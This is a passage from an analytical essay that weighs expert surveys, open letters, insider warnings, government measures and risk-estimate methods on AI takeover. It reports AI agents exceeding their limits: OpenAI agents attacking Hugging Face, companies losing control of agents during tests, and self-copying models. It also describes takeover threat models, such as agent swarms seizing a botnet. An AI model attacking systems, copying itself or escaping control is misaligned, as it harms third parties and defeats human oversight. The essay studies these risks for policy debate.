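These replies answer the simplest version of the criticism, that worried researchers were more likely to respond because they saw that the survey was about extinction. They do not rule out subtler differences between the people who responded and the 85 or 90 percent who did not. AI Impacts also found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates of it. Either studying the risk makes people more worried, or worried people choose to study it, and the survey cannot show which.

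AI Impacts finds its respondents through conference papers and one journal, and the leading AI companies now publish less there. Portfolio explains that the 2024 survey therefore probably includes too few researchers from those companies. These researchers have seen the newest systems but also have a financial interest in the technology, so including too few of them could distort the results in either direction.

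People with a particular interest in the subject have given very different estimates. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk gave a median of 25 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median between 40 and 60 percent among the audience at a Harvard event, who answered a version of AI Impacts' general question beforehand. People who attend a talk on existential risk are likely to be worried already, but other differences also contribute to the gap between 5 and 50 percent. The audience's question referred to "unimpeded" development, and they chose from ranges instead of writing a number. They also answered more than two years after the researchers in the 2023 survey.

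Palisade Research, a non-profit, used its own contacts to find 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for filmed interviews, and had released 12 of them when SMARTmania described the project. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, which he called absurdly high. Palisade acknowledges that safety staff and people with something to say are over-represented, so the interviews can't be used to estimate how many insiders are alarmed, though they do explain why some are.

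Some researchers refuse to give a number. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance that advanced AI would, before 2050, cause extinction or a comparable permanent loss of human control. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University answered 60 to 80 percent. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak, while a third group said that nobody knows enough to estimate it. In a survey that accepts only numbers, researchers in that third group have to guess or skip the question, so the average makes researchers look more confident than they are.

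The surveys define catastrophe differently. The MIT panel's definition included a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or damage to democracy or privacy on the scale of a civilisation. A severe hurricane can cause losses that large, so the panel's results are compatible with a very low chance of takeover. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts and experienced forecasters, used a much higher threshold in spring 2026. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, it asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population, which is still far from extinction. IDM reports an estimate from an earlier tournament at the same institute of about a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI this century.

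### Interviews about automated AI research

Surveys rarely record why people answer as they do, so Field and colleagues interviewed researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. They asked whether AI would automate AI research, how companies would use such systems, and what governments should do.

Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, participants said it would make other dangers worse, because faster research would bring every dangerous ability sooner. Most did not describe it as a separate disaster. In 17, they feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or regulate it. This concern applies even without an intelligence explosion, because steady progress can also be too fast for lawmakers.

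Many participants were both worried and sceptical. In 16 interviews, they gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. The most common reason, raised in 11 interviews, was limited computing power. An AI system may produce many ideas quickly, but it still needs chips and time to test them. Five participants thought a lack of good data might hold progress back.

Fifteen participants also distinguished carrying out research from deciding what research to do, and many expected the second skill to be harder to automate. A doctoral student argued that most ideas are mediocre and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise the few important ones in advance. *AI 2027* makes a similar distinction when describing Agent-2's strengths and weaknesses.

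Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. The others disagreed about when it would happen, how fast it would go and what obstacles it would meet. One researcher at a leading company saw self-improvement as a gradual process that had already begun, so he objected to treating it as a sudden future event.

Many participants expected companies to keep their best research systems private. In twelve interviews, participants mentioned the advantage this would give over competitors, and in ten they mentioned the shortage of computing power, since chips that serve customers cannot also run experiments. Others thought companies would have to sell their best models to satisfy investors. If companies keep them private, outsiders will have less evidence of how quickly AI research is accelerating, and a government waiting for warning signs might see them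 too late.

The participants do not represent AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 157 declined or did not take part. They recruited seven through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops on related topics, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Some of those contacts came from a training programme for AI safety researchers. People recruited this way are more likely than most researchers to have thought about automated AI research, and perhaps to worry about it. The finding that 20 of the 25 considered it a leading risk therefore does not show that 80 percent of AI researchers do.

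The counts are approximate, too, and less informative than the reasons people gave. A single author identified the themes in the interviews, and the language model Claude sorted participants' positions for some of the results. The abstract says that 17 of the 25 participants expected advanced research systems to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments. But the main text reports that only half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep these systems internal, while six gave mixed answers.

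### The divide between companies and universities

Field and colleagues found that researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements. University researchers more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. Seven participants worked at those companies when interviewed, four had left them, and nine were at universities, so interviewing a few different people might have changed the pattern.

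One exception was a professor who saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student. He imagined AI searching through an enormous number of ways to design and train a model, then using the results to improve itself. Universities as a whole seem less receptive to such ideas. Another academic participant said anyone who raised them risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

Participants explained the divide in several ways. A former company researcher said that people inside the companies had seen AI improve quickly and earlier objections prove false. University researchers remember decades of broken promises about AI, and their profession rewards them for finding faults. Some people may also leave universities for the companies because they already believe in rapid progress. Sceptics added that companies depend on investors and have reason to exaggerate.

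Governments should give company researchers' views extra weight if their greater confidence comes from better evidence, but not if it comes from self-selection or money. The interviews cannot show which explanation is right, since all three could influence the same person. A government could learn more by obtaining the evidence directly, for instance by requiring companies to report how much of their research AI carries out.

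### Pace, red lines and transparency

AI Impacts came close to asking what governments should do when it asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. In 2023, 35 percent chose a slower pace, 27 percent the current one and 38 percent a faster one. According to Portfolio, the shares in December 2024 were 34, 29 and 34 percent. The share choosing a much slower pace rose from 5 to 9 percent.

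Researchers who worry about extinction do not always want AI progress to slow. In 2024, 51 percent of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10 percent chance, but only 34 percent wanted slower progress. Even if everyone who wanted slower progress belonged to the more worried group, about a third of that group did not want slower progress. They may have thought that AI's benefits, such as cures for diseases, justified the risk, or that slower progress would not make AI safer.

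Respondents also had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This removes one of the main objections to a slowdown, that rivals would not slow down too. A researcher who would welcome slower AI progress worldwide might still oppose a law that slowed only American companies.

The Cybernews poll found more support for restraint. Alliancy reports that nearly 40 percent of respondents wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models and another 15.7 percent wanted a temporary halt, while about a quarter preferred the current pace. Cybernews ran the poll a few weeks after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slower pace, and their statements may have influenced the answers. Cybernews also asked about the most powerful models rather than AI in general. The samples differ too, so the two surveys do not prove that researchers have changed their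 minds.

Researchers agree more about safety research. In 2024, 72 percent of AI Impacts' respondents wanted society to give it higher priority, compared with 70 percent a year earlier. AI Impacts defined such research to include making AI systems understandable and formally checking that they behave as intended. People who reject takeover scenarios can support this work because it would also make hospital software more reliable.

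When AI Impacts asked in 2024 which dangers deserved concern over the next thirty years, more respondents were concerned about misinformation than about takeover. Substantial or extreme concern was expressed by 83 percent about AI making false information easier to spread, 77 percent about the manipulation of public opinion, and 46 percent about powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 percent of whom named existential risk as their main concern when they could write any answer.

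These results are consistent with the extinction estimates, because a person can believe that takeover has a 10 percent chance and still be more concerned about false information, which is already spreading. Grace and colleagues point out that "concern" might reflect either how likely an event seems or how bad it would be. Still, it would be wrong to say that AI researchers worry mainly about takeover.

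Field and colleagues asked their interviewees about "red lines", limits that should prompt a major response from developers or governments if AI crosses them. One example, from an international statement, is that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Red lines could let people who disagree about the future agree on what would change their minds. Participants were divided on whether this would work, and even supporters saw serious difficulties.

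The main difficulty is specifying the limit. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes what people fear, but it is hard to measure, and a broad definition would include an ordinary program that makes other software run faster. A benchmark score is easy to measure but may have little to do with the danger. A forecasting researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the underlying risk. Sarma and colleagues had similar doubts about tying a fixed response to a warning sign.

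Participants also doubted that anyone could enforce a red line. A company researcher called it "a nightmare" to make developers prove that they were complying, and others feared that enforcement would require unacceptable surveillance. One participant warned that a limit might be set too early and block useful work, or too late to be of any use. Another called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude rule will sometimes stop the wrong project, but everyone can see what it requires, and officials have little room to make exceptions for a favoured company.

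Many sceptics of red lines preferred transparency. They suggested that companies report how far AI had automated their research, reveal more about the models they used internally, and keep people meaningfully involved in oversight. According to the abstract, almost all participants favoured such measures. The main text counts five who clearly preferred them to fixed thresholds, often without being asked directly, so the interviews are better evidence that researchers like transparency than that they would choose it over firm limits. One company researcher's reason was that AI might soon cross any threshold set today without much happening, and the rule would then have blocked progress for nothing.

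## Public statements by researchers and the response of governments

Four open letters have most influenced the debate about AI takeover, and their signatories agreed to very different things. Unlike survey respondents, who choose their own answers, signatories endorse wording that somebody else chose, so a letter's exact text matters more than the number of signatures.

### The 2023 letters

The first of these statements was the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which Yudkowsky refused to sign. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. Other AI research could continue. The letter's concerns ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to machines that might replace people, so someone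 who shared only one of them could sign.

Staff at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, wrote the letter with advice from Bengio, Russell and others. The remaining signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. Days later, the institute acknowledged in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that not all signatories fully agreed with it.

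For *Why They're Worried* (2023), MIT students Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories of the letter calling for a six-month pause to ask why they had signed. Of these, 37 contributed, 21 of them in interviews. Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about. Some wanted to give companies an excuse to be cautious, and others hoped to get regulators' attention. Their worries included misinformation, unhealthy attachment to chatbots and the concentration of power.

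Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told the students that he "disagreed with almost every line" of the pause letter he had signed. But he also raised the possibility of regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons, a stricter measure than anything in the letter. James Koppel, another signatory, thought even a 1 percent chance of extinction was reason enough not to build more powerful AI. The paper was coursework and had not been peer reviewed, and the people who replied may differ from those who did not. Still, it shows that signing the letter is poor evidence of what a person expects AI to do.

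The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published its short *Statement on AI Risk* in May 2023. The signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Signing did not commit them to a probability, a date, a policy or a view of how AI might kill people. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1 percent could sign, because even that risk deserves serious effort, and so could someone who thinks it is 90 percent.

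The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, claimed more than the signatories had. The headline of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) described the risk of extinction from AI as "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had agreed only that both risks should be priorities, and a society can prioritise two risks without thinking them equally likely or severe.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026. Before the talk, 93 percent of the 89 people who answered both questionnaires agreed with the Center's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but only 57 percent put the risk at 40 percent or more. At least 36 percent therefore supported making the risk a priority while putting it below 40 percent. The audience was unusually worried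 even before the talk. In a 2023 poll, 70 percent of American voters agreed with the same statement, and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates did in a 2024 survey.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

The third letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, appeared on 22 October 2025 and was covered that day in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Its signatories asked governments for a specific policy, a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, as well as "strong public buy-in". They did not have to agree that superintelligence was close or that it would take over. The preamble lists other concerns, including economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and threats to national security.

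Signatories disagreed about whether they had asked for a ban. Russell described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures, according to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. Both readings fit the text, because the prohibition would end once certain conditions were met, and how strict it is depends on how hard those conditions are to meet. The statement does not specify who would decide that scientists agreed, how to measure public support, or how governments would enforce the prohibition.

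One copy of the statement gives 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, while another page on the institute's site gives 134,015. Members of the public could sign, so neither total measures expert opinion. The institute also commissioned a poll, from which its president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll found that 5 percent supported the existing lack of regulation, but the other 95 percent did not necessarily oppose a race. In the same poll, 64 percent wanted superintelligence to wait until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, which is closer to what the signatories asked for.

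### "Pacing the Frontier"

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published the fourth letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that these tools would let governments and companies slow AI development together if that ever became necessary. The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

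Some reports missed this distinction. *Doomsday tech*, an AFP article in Prothom Alo, describes the letter as a call for Washington to support a coordinated slowdown. A legislator who relied on that description would think 1,200 AI workers had backed a slowdown in July, although some of them were unsure whether one would ever be needed.

Of the four letters, this one comes closest to the premises of a sudden takeover scenario. Its signatories accepted "a real risk" of AI advancing too fast for people to understand or control, but they did not claim that AI systems would seek power or defeat humanity. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints their individual comments, which differ widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but thought it negligent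 not to have a plan for one. A third OpenAI employee opposed stopping and looked forward to living alongside many superintelligent systems.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said after the Hugging Face attack that companies might have to pace development so that society could prepare. By one rough count based on LinkedIn staff numbers, nearly 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed on the day of publication, compared with about 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google DeepMind. These figures do not show what share of AI researchers are worried, because they include employees who do no research and because people may decline to sign for many reasons.

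Soares thought the letter too mild. He compared AI to a bridge that some engineers gave a 2 to 20 percent chance of collapse and others more than 90 percent. He argued that the authorities would close such a bridge at once, and that nobody would introduce the problem by praising the better commutes it might bring. Mowshowitz replied that the wording was deliberately ambiguous so that people with different views could sign. Such wording helps build a coalition, but it means the letter cannot show how many signatories share Soares's fears.

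### The warnings of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused both Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), however, he says that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, but did not call it fake.

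The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* also quotes Coxon as finding it "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" of how AI would end humanity, so his resignation does not support the particular events in *AI 2027*. MIRI would not see this difficulty as a weakness, for the reasons it gives in its comparison with chess.

Evan Hubinger leads work at Anthropic on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he agreed with Coxon and put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. This is more pessimistic than the 10 percent median in the latest AI Impacts survey, which set no deadline and asked about more than extinction. Hubinger also admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe and was not clearly on track to find one. Outsiders can examine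 that admission more easily than his percentage, because they can ask the company to publish a plan and look for flaws in it.

Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that more senior employees were generally more concerned. This may be because senior staff know more about unreleased systems, or because worried people stay longer and get promoted at a company founded to work on AI safety. Axios calls the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but argues that it would be reckless to ignore people who have seen unreleased models.

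Days later, Dario Amodei published the essay in which he proposed a managed slowdown. He also warned that AI might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months, as Franzen (2026) recalls in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. Amodei had in mind a swarm of AI agents that would control a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and might cause billions of dollars in damage. Some experts consider this far-fetched because the internet is so fragmented.

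Amodei's prediction is easier to test than Hubinger's. He described what AI might be capable of, so a year without an attack would not prove him wrong, but evaluators could release agents into a sealed copy of a large network and measure how far they spread. If the agents succeeded, that would be a strong reason to improve the security of power grids and banks. It would not establish that an AI takeover was likely, because a botnet could cut off electricity and kill people without giving AI lasting control over anything.

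Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity. He recently warned that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams, a progressive American news site. His estimate doesn't include a deadline, so a legislator could accept it and still ask why the opportunity to act would close in one year instead of five.

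In 2023, Meta's leaders did not sign the statement on extinction risk from AI. In November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people might lose control of AI that improves itself. He rejected handing society over to AI and urged the industry to leave its "default path". Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, noted that Wang neither promised that Meta would slow down nor asked the government to require it to. Fithian wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately and the United States to negotiate an international agreement with China. Wang's post shows a change in what a senior Meta executive will say publicly, but it gives no sign that the company's plans have changed.

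### The doubters

Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that percentage estimates of doom were "absolutely unscientific" and that the situation was "still controllable". But he also wants governments to regulate AI, using an "agile" approach that keeps up with the technology, and legislators could follow that advice without relying on any such estimate.

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne who also sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, rejects the arguments themselves as "sci-fi." He thinks AI companies find them tempting because they help with recruitment. His experience is more relevant to whether AI agents could break into many well-defended systems and keep control of them than to whether training could give a superintelligence the wrong goals.

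Other critics fear the people who control AI more than AI itself. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein thinks there is no risk that superintelligence is coming and worries about authoritarian uses of AI. In a report by TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington state, LeCun says the greatest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI" because AI will increasingly determine what information people see. Neither concern depends on superintelligence, but both weigh against proposals that would leave AI under the control of a few licensed companies.

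Franzen, a technology journalist, argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence. This does not follow, because intelligence affects how well a system pursues its goals, not which goals it has, as Bostrom's paperclip machine illustrates. Franzen's other argument, that people could defend themselves with their own AI systems, is better, although it requires those systems to keep acting in people's interests.

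The two camps' immediate priorities overlap. Russell signed the extinction statement and the call to prohibit superintelligence, but he told AFP that existential fears are not about current systems. He thinks human misuse, such as a terrorist attack planned with AI, is the greater risk over the next year or two. Franzen is also worried mainly about misuse and wants countries and companies to cooperate on AI security.

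### Who benefits from warnings and dismissals

Warnings about AI takeover can help an AI company by making its products seem powerful, which is useful to Anthropic and OpenAI as both prepare to sell shares to the public. They can also encourage rules that large companies can afford more easily than new competitors. Dismissing the danger can be equally useful. A company that persuades officials there is no danger avoids the cost of tests and delays, and a government that wants to beat China has a motive to play down the risks of racing. LeCun now runs a company that pursues an alternative to large language models, so he would benefit if investors lost confidence in them.

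Since almost everyone has some interest, it helps to consider what a person gives up by making a statement. Coxon left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have become his, which makes it hard to argue that he was trying to raise their value, though he still has shares in OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI employees gave up much less by signing "Pacing the Frontier", because their employers supported the letter and any restrictions that followed would also apply to competitors.

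OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August 2026, then resumed under tighter controls. Earlier that year, Anthropic dropped a promise to halt development if it could not control the risks, arguing that less cautious rivals would dominate the industry if it stopped alone. Anthropic's decision suggests that even sincere fear of AI will not by itself make companies stop. It does not prove that the company's warnings are insincere, since someone who truly feared AI might make the same decision.

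### What governments have done

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The American government's response only partly supports this comparison. In May 2025, within weeks of the publication of *AI 2027*, Vice President J. D. Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it and was worried about such developments. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause as well.

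In September 2026, Vance dismissed AI regulation, according to a Guardian report that Franzen links to. The scenario had brought the question to his attention, but he did not reach the conclusion many of its supporters had hoped for. Readers of a story about a race with China can conclude either that the countries must cooperate or that the United States must win.

President Trump takes the second view. He has said he does not want restrictions that would make the country "come in second to China", and he has signed executive orders to limit state regulation of AI. Even so, AFP reports that officials in his administration were worried enough about the newest models' hacking abilities to delay recent releases by Anthropic and OpenAI. TVW describes a voluntary arrangement in which developers let American intelligence agencies examine frontier models before release.

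Under this arrangement, a company can refuse to take part, and examinations before release can miss internal use, a gap that *AI 2027* also exposed in the proposed testing law. Officials do not have to believe in an AI takeover to fix either problem.

Some state and foreign laws are binding. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission broader powers over general-purpose models. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from their providers, evaluate the models and impose fines. Companies with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. The law's preamble lists models that copy themselves, a possible step towards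 takeover, among these risks. It also lists help for makers of chemical weapons and harmful discrimination, so the law does not depend on takeover scenarios.

Only a few politicians have proposed measures as strong as MIRI's. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a cabinet-level agency to oversee AI. After Wang's post in November, Sanders urged the new Democratic majority in Congress to adopt such measures, and Representative Yassamin Ansari said they could not wait until 2027. Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, has made a nonbinding appeal to governments for "cast-iron guarantees" of AI safety (Fortune, 2026).

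Voters may be more receptive than the administration. In a September poll of about 2,300 people by Blue Rose Research, 64 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. The firm is aligned with the Democrats, and a technology think tank has accused it of using leading questions in its AI polling. The result is also weak evidence of support for emergency measures, because it concerns what might happen eventually.

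Legislators can defend every measure now in force by citing tests of AI capabilities or past incidents, without mentioning a takeover. This makes the measures easier to pass, but such evidence always comes from existing systems. If MIRI is right that weaker systems reveal little about how a superintelligence would behave, laws based only on observed incidents could come too late. The table separates measures by whether the argument for them depends on a takeover scenario, not by whether they would work.

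| Measure | Status | Does its justification need a takeover scenario? | Other grounds for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination of new models by American intelligence agencies | Voluntary | No | Tests show that the models have strong hacking abilities |
| Executive orders limiting state AI rules | Signed | No | Competition with China and the cost of following different state laws |
| Incident reporting under New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No | AI agents have already attacked another company |
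| European Commission's powers over general-purpose models | In force since August 2026 | No, although the law covers models that copy themselves | Misuse, discrimination and serious accidents |
| Licences for AI developers, which Russell supports | Proposed | Partly, if the aim is to control future superintelligence | Misuse of existing models, and the precedent of aviation and medicine |
| Tools for slowing AI development, requested in "Pacing the Frontier" | Proposed | No, but it relies on a forecast that AI research may speed up sharply | Time to repair defences after an incident |
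| Temporary pause until federal safety rules exist | In the Sanders–Casar bill | Partly, because a long pause is harder to justify by past incidents alone | Companies have lost control of agents during tests |
| Ban on superintelligence | In the Sanders–Casar bill | Mostly, although the takeover need not be sudden | Fear of mass unemployment or concentrated power, and lack of public consent |

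## Whether scenarios and risk estimates are reliable forecasts

Legislators considering a long pause or a ban on superintelligence will hear very different estimates of the danger. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 10 to 20 percent for Hinton and 99.99 percent for Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, while LeCun thinks such a disaster is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives a figure like his is "really just making a wild guess". Scenarios such as *AI 2027* also describe events that nobody has seen, but people can already check some of their early predictions.

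### The case against extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor argued against using these figures in a 2024 essay for AI as Normal Technology, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They think a forecaster could defend a probability by pointing to similar past events, a tested theory or a good personal record, and that nobody can point to any of these for human extinction caused by AI.

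Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Even for something as unusual as a country leaving the euro, forecasters can look at other treaty withdrawals or forced currency changes. For AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and that such deaths would reflect current systems rather than the future ones people fear.

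A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No one has recorded an asteroid impact that destroyed a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often large ones occur. There is no comparable model of technological progress and government.

Forecasters are left to rely on personal judgement, which varies widely. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants estimated various risks and tried to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the middle half of the experts' answers ran from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median among superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events such as elections, was 0.38 percent.

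Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good record on other questions shows that a forecaster can estimate rare risks. Suppose two forecasters always know the true probability of an event, but one never gives less than 1 percent and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If both forecast a wide range of events, most of them fairly common, their scores will be almost identical. Under one standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which forecaster was better. The same rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has good reason to round up.

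The hundred million figure depends on mixing rare events with common ones. Given a thousand one-in-a-million events, the second forecaster would expect about ten to happen. Almost certainly none would, so the mistake would show quickly. But an official would still need a reason to think that skill at forecasting those events carried over to AI, which is the reference class problem again.

Finally, they argue on political grounds that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that a forecaster's hunch doesn't meet that standard. For example, a company that has to stop using an open model could fairly ask where the 10 percent estimate came from.

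Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay in September 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, with a preface that narrows its target. They do not accuse forecasters of deliberately misleading people. They support numerical forecasts in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. They want policymakers to understand that extinction estimates, unlike most forecasts they see, do not come from "a validated model or method". They do not object to preparing for rare disasters, and their follow-up, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, criticises governments for ignoring numerical warnings about pandemics before COVID.

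### Whether a government can avoid estimating

A common reply is that refusing to estimate a risk also amounts to an estimate. One reader of the 2024 essay argued that if nobody can say how large the risk is, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary, or that it would probably increase the risk, yet they claim both. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, has a similar difficulty in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026). She thinks predictions of AI catastrophe vary widely because "we are clueless", but also that the superforecasters' low figures are probably closer to the truth.

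The reply succeeds against anyone who presents inaction as neutral. Suppose a £1 billion programme would halve the risk of a disaster that a parliament would pay £10 trillion to avoid. The programme is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.02 percent (0.5 × 0.0002 × £10 trillion = £1 billion). A parliament that rejects it may believe the risk is lower, or may doubt that the programme would work. Rejecting it therefore implies some view of the risk, but not a particular number.

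The reply also does not make a figure of 10 percent more reliable, so an official who has to act on some assumption still has no reason to choose that one. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is reasonable for a ban on open models but harder to defend for a cheap measure such as incident reporting, because a government that does nothing also owes an explanation to the people who would bear the risk.

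A product manager at Metaculus, a forecasting website, defends probabilities in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* because they let others see who is consistently accurate. This is a good argument for numerical forecasts of AI progress, which people can check within a few years. The argument doesn't apply to forecasts of human extinction, because no one would survive to check whether they were right.

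### The arithmetic of steps and routes

Longer scenarios are less likely to come true in full. If a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five happening is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. With ten such steps, it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. Lifland accepted this drawback for *AI 2027* and said on the AXRP podcast that specific possibilities are worth working through even if each is unlikely.

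Marcus multiplies the chances of the steps as if they were independent, which gives too low an answer when the steps tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 75 percent chance that AI progress will be fast, in which case each of five steps has a 95 percent chance, and a 25 percent chance that it will be slow, in which case each has a 35 percent chance. Each step then has an 80 percent chance overall. Multiplying those five chances gives about 33 percent, but the chance that all five steps happen is about 58 percent. The result also covers only one scenario, and AI could take over in other ways.

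Adding steps to a scenario makes it less likely, but people who fear a takeover often calculate the chance that at least one of several routes leads to disaster, which rises with each route added. If there are five independent routes, each with a 5 percent chance, the combined chance is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent.

This answer is too high if the routes depend on the same condition. Suppose all five require a superintelligence with hostile goals, which has a 10 percent chance of existing, and that each route would then independently have a 50 percent chance of success. Each route still has a 5 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 9.7 percent. Adding more routes that depend on the same condition could not raise that chance above 10 percent.

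Each route to disaster also has to be enough by itself, meaning that it would probably be fatal even if everything else went well. The forum commenter Violet Hour raised this objection to an argument that humanity would be doomed if any one of several things were true, such as having less than 20 years to prepare for AGI or finding it hard to give AI suitable goals. If people had little time but the technical problem turned out to be easy, they might survive.

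Estimates that break the question into steps still depend on guesswork. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* assigns probabilities to 11 claims and calculates a risk of about 37.5 percent. The author thought this was far too high and adjusted for possible biases, which cut the estimate by a factor of about 11, to 3.38 percent. A year later, the author raised it to 17.42 percent.

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates estimated the risk of a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AGI at about 1.6 percent and warned that averages mislead when the chance of each step is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. For example, if half of all plausible sets of assumptions imply a risk of 0.1 percent and the other half imply 19.9 percent, the average is 10 percent, although no set gives that answer. Bates is right that the average hides this disagreement, but a government comparing expected losses would still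 have to use it, because the high-risk assumptions might be correct.

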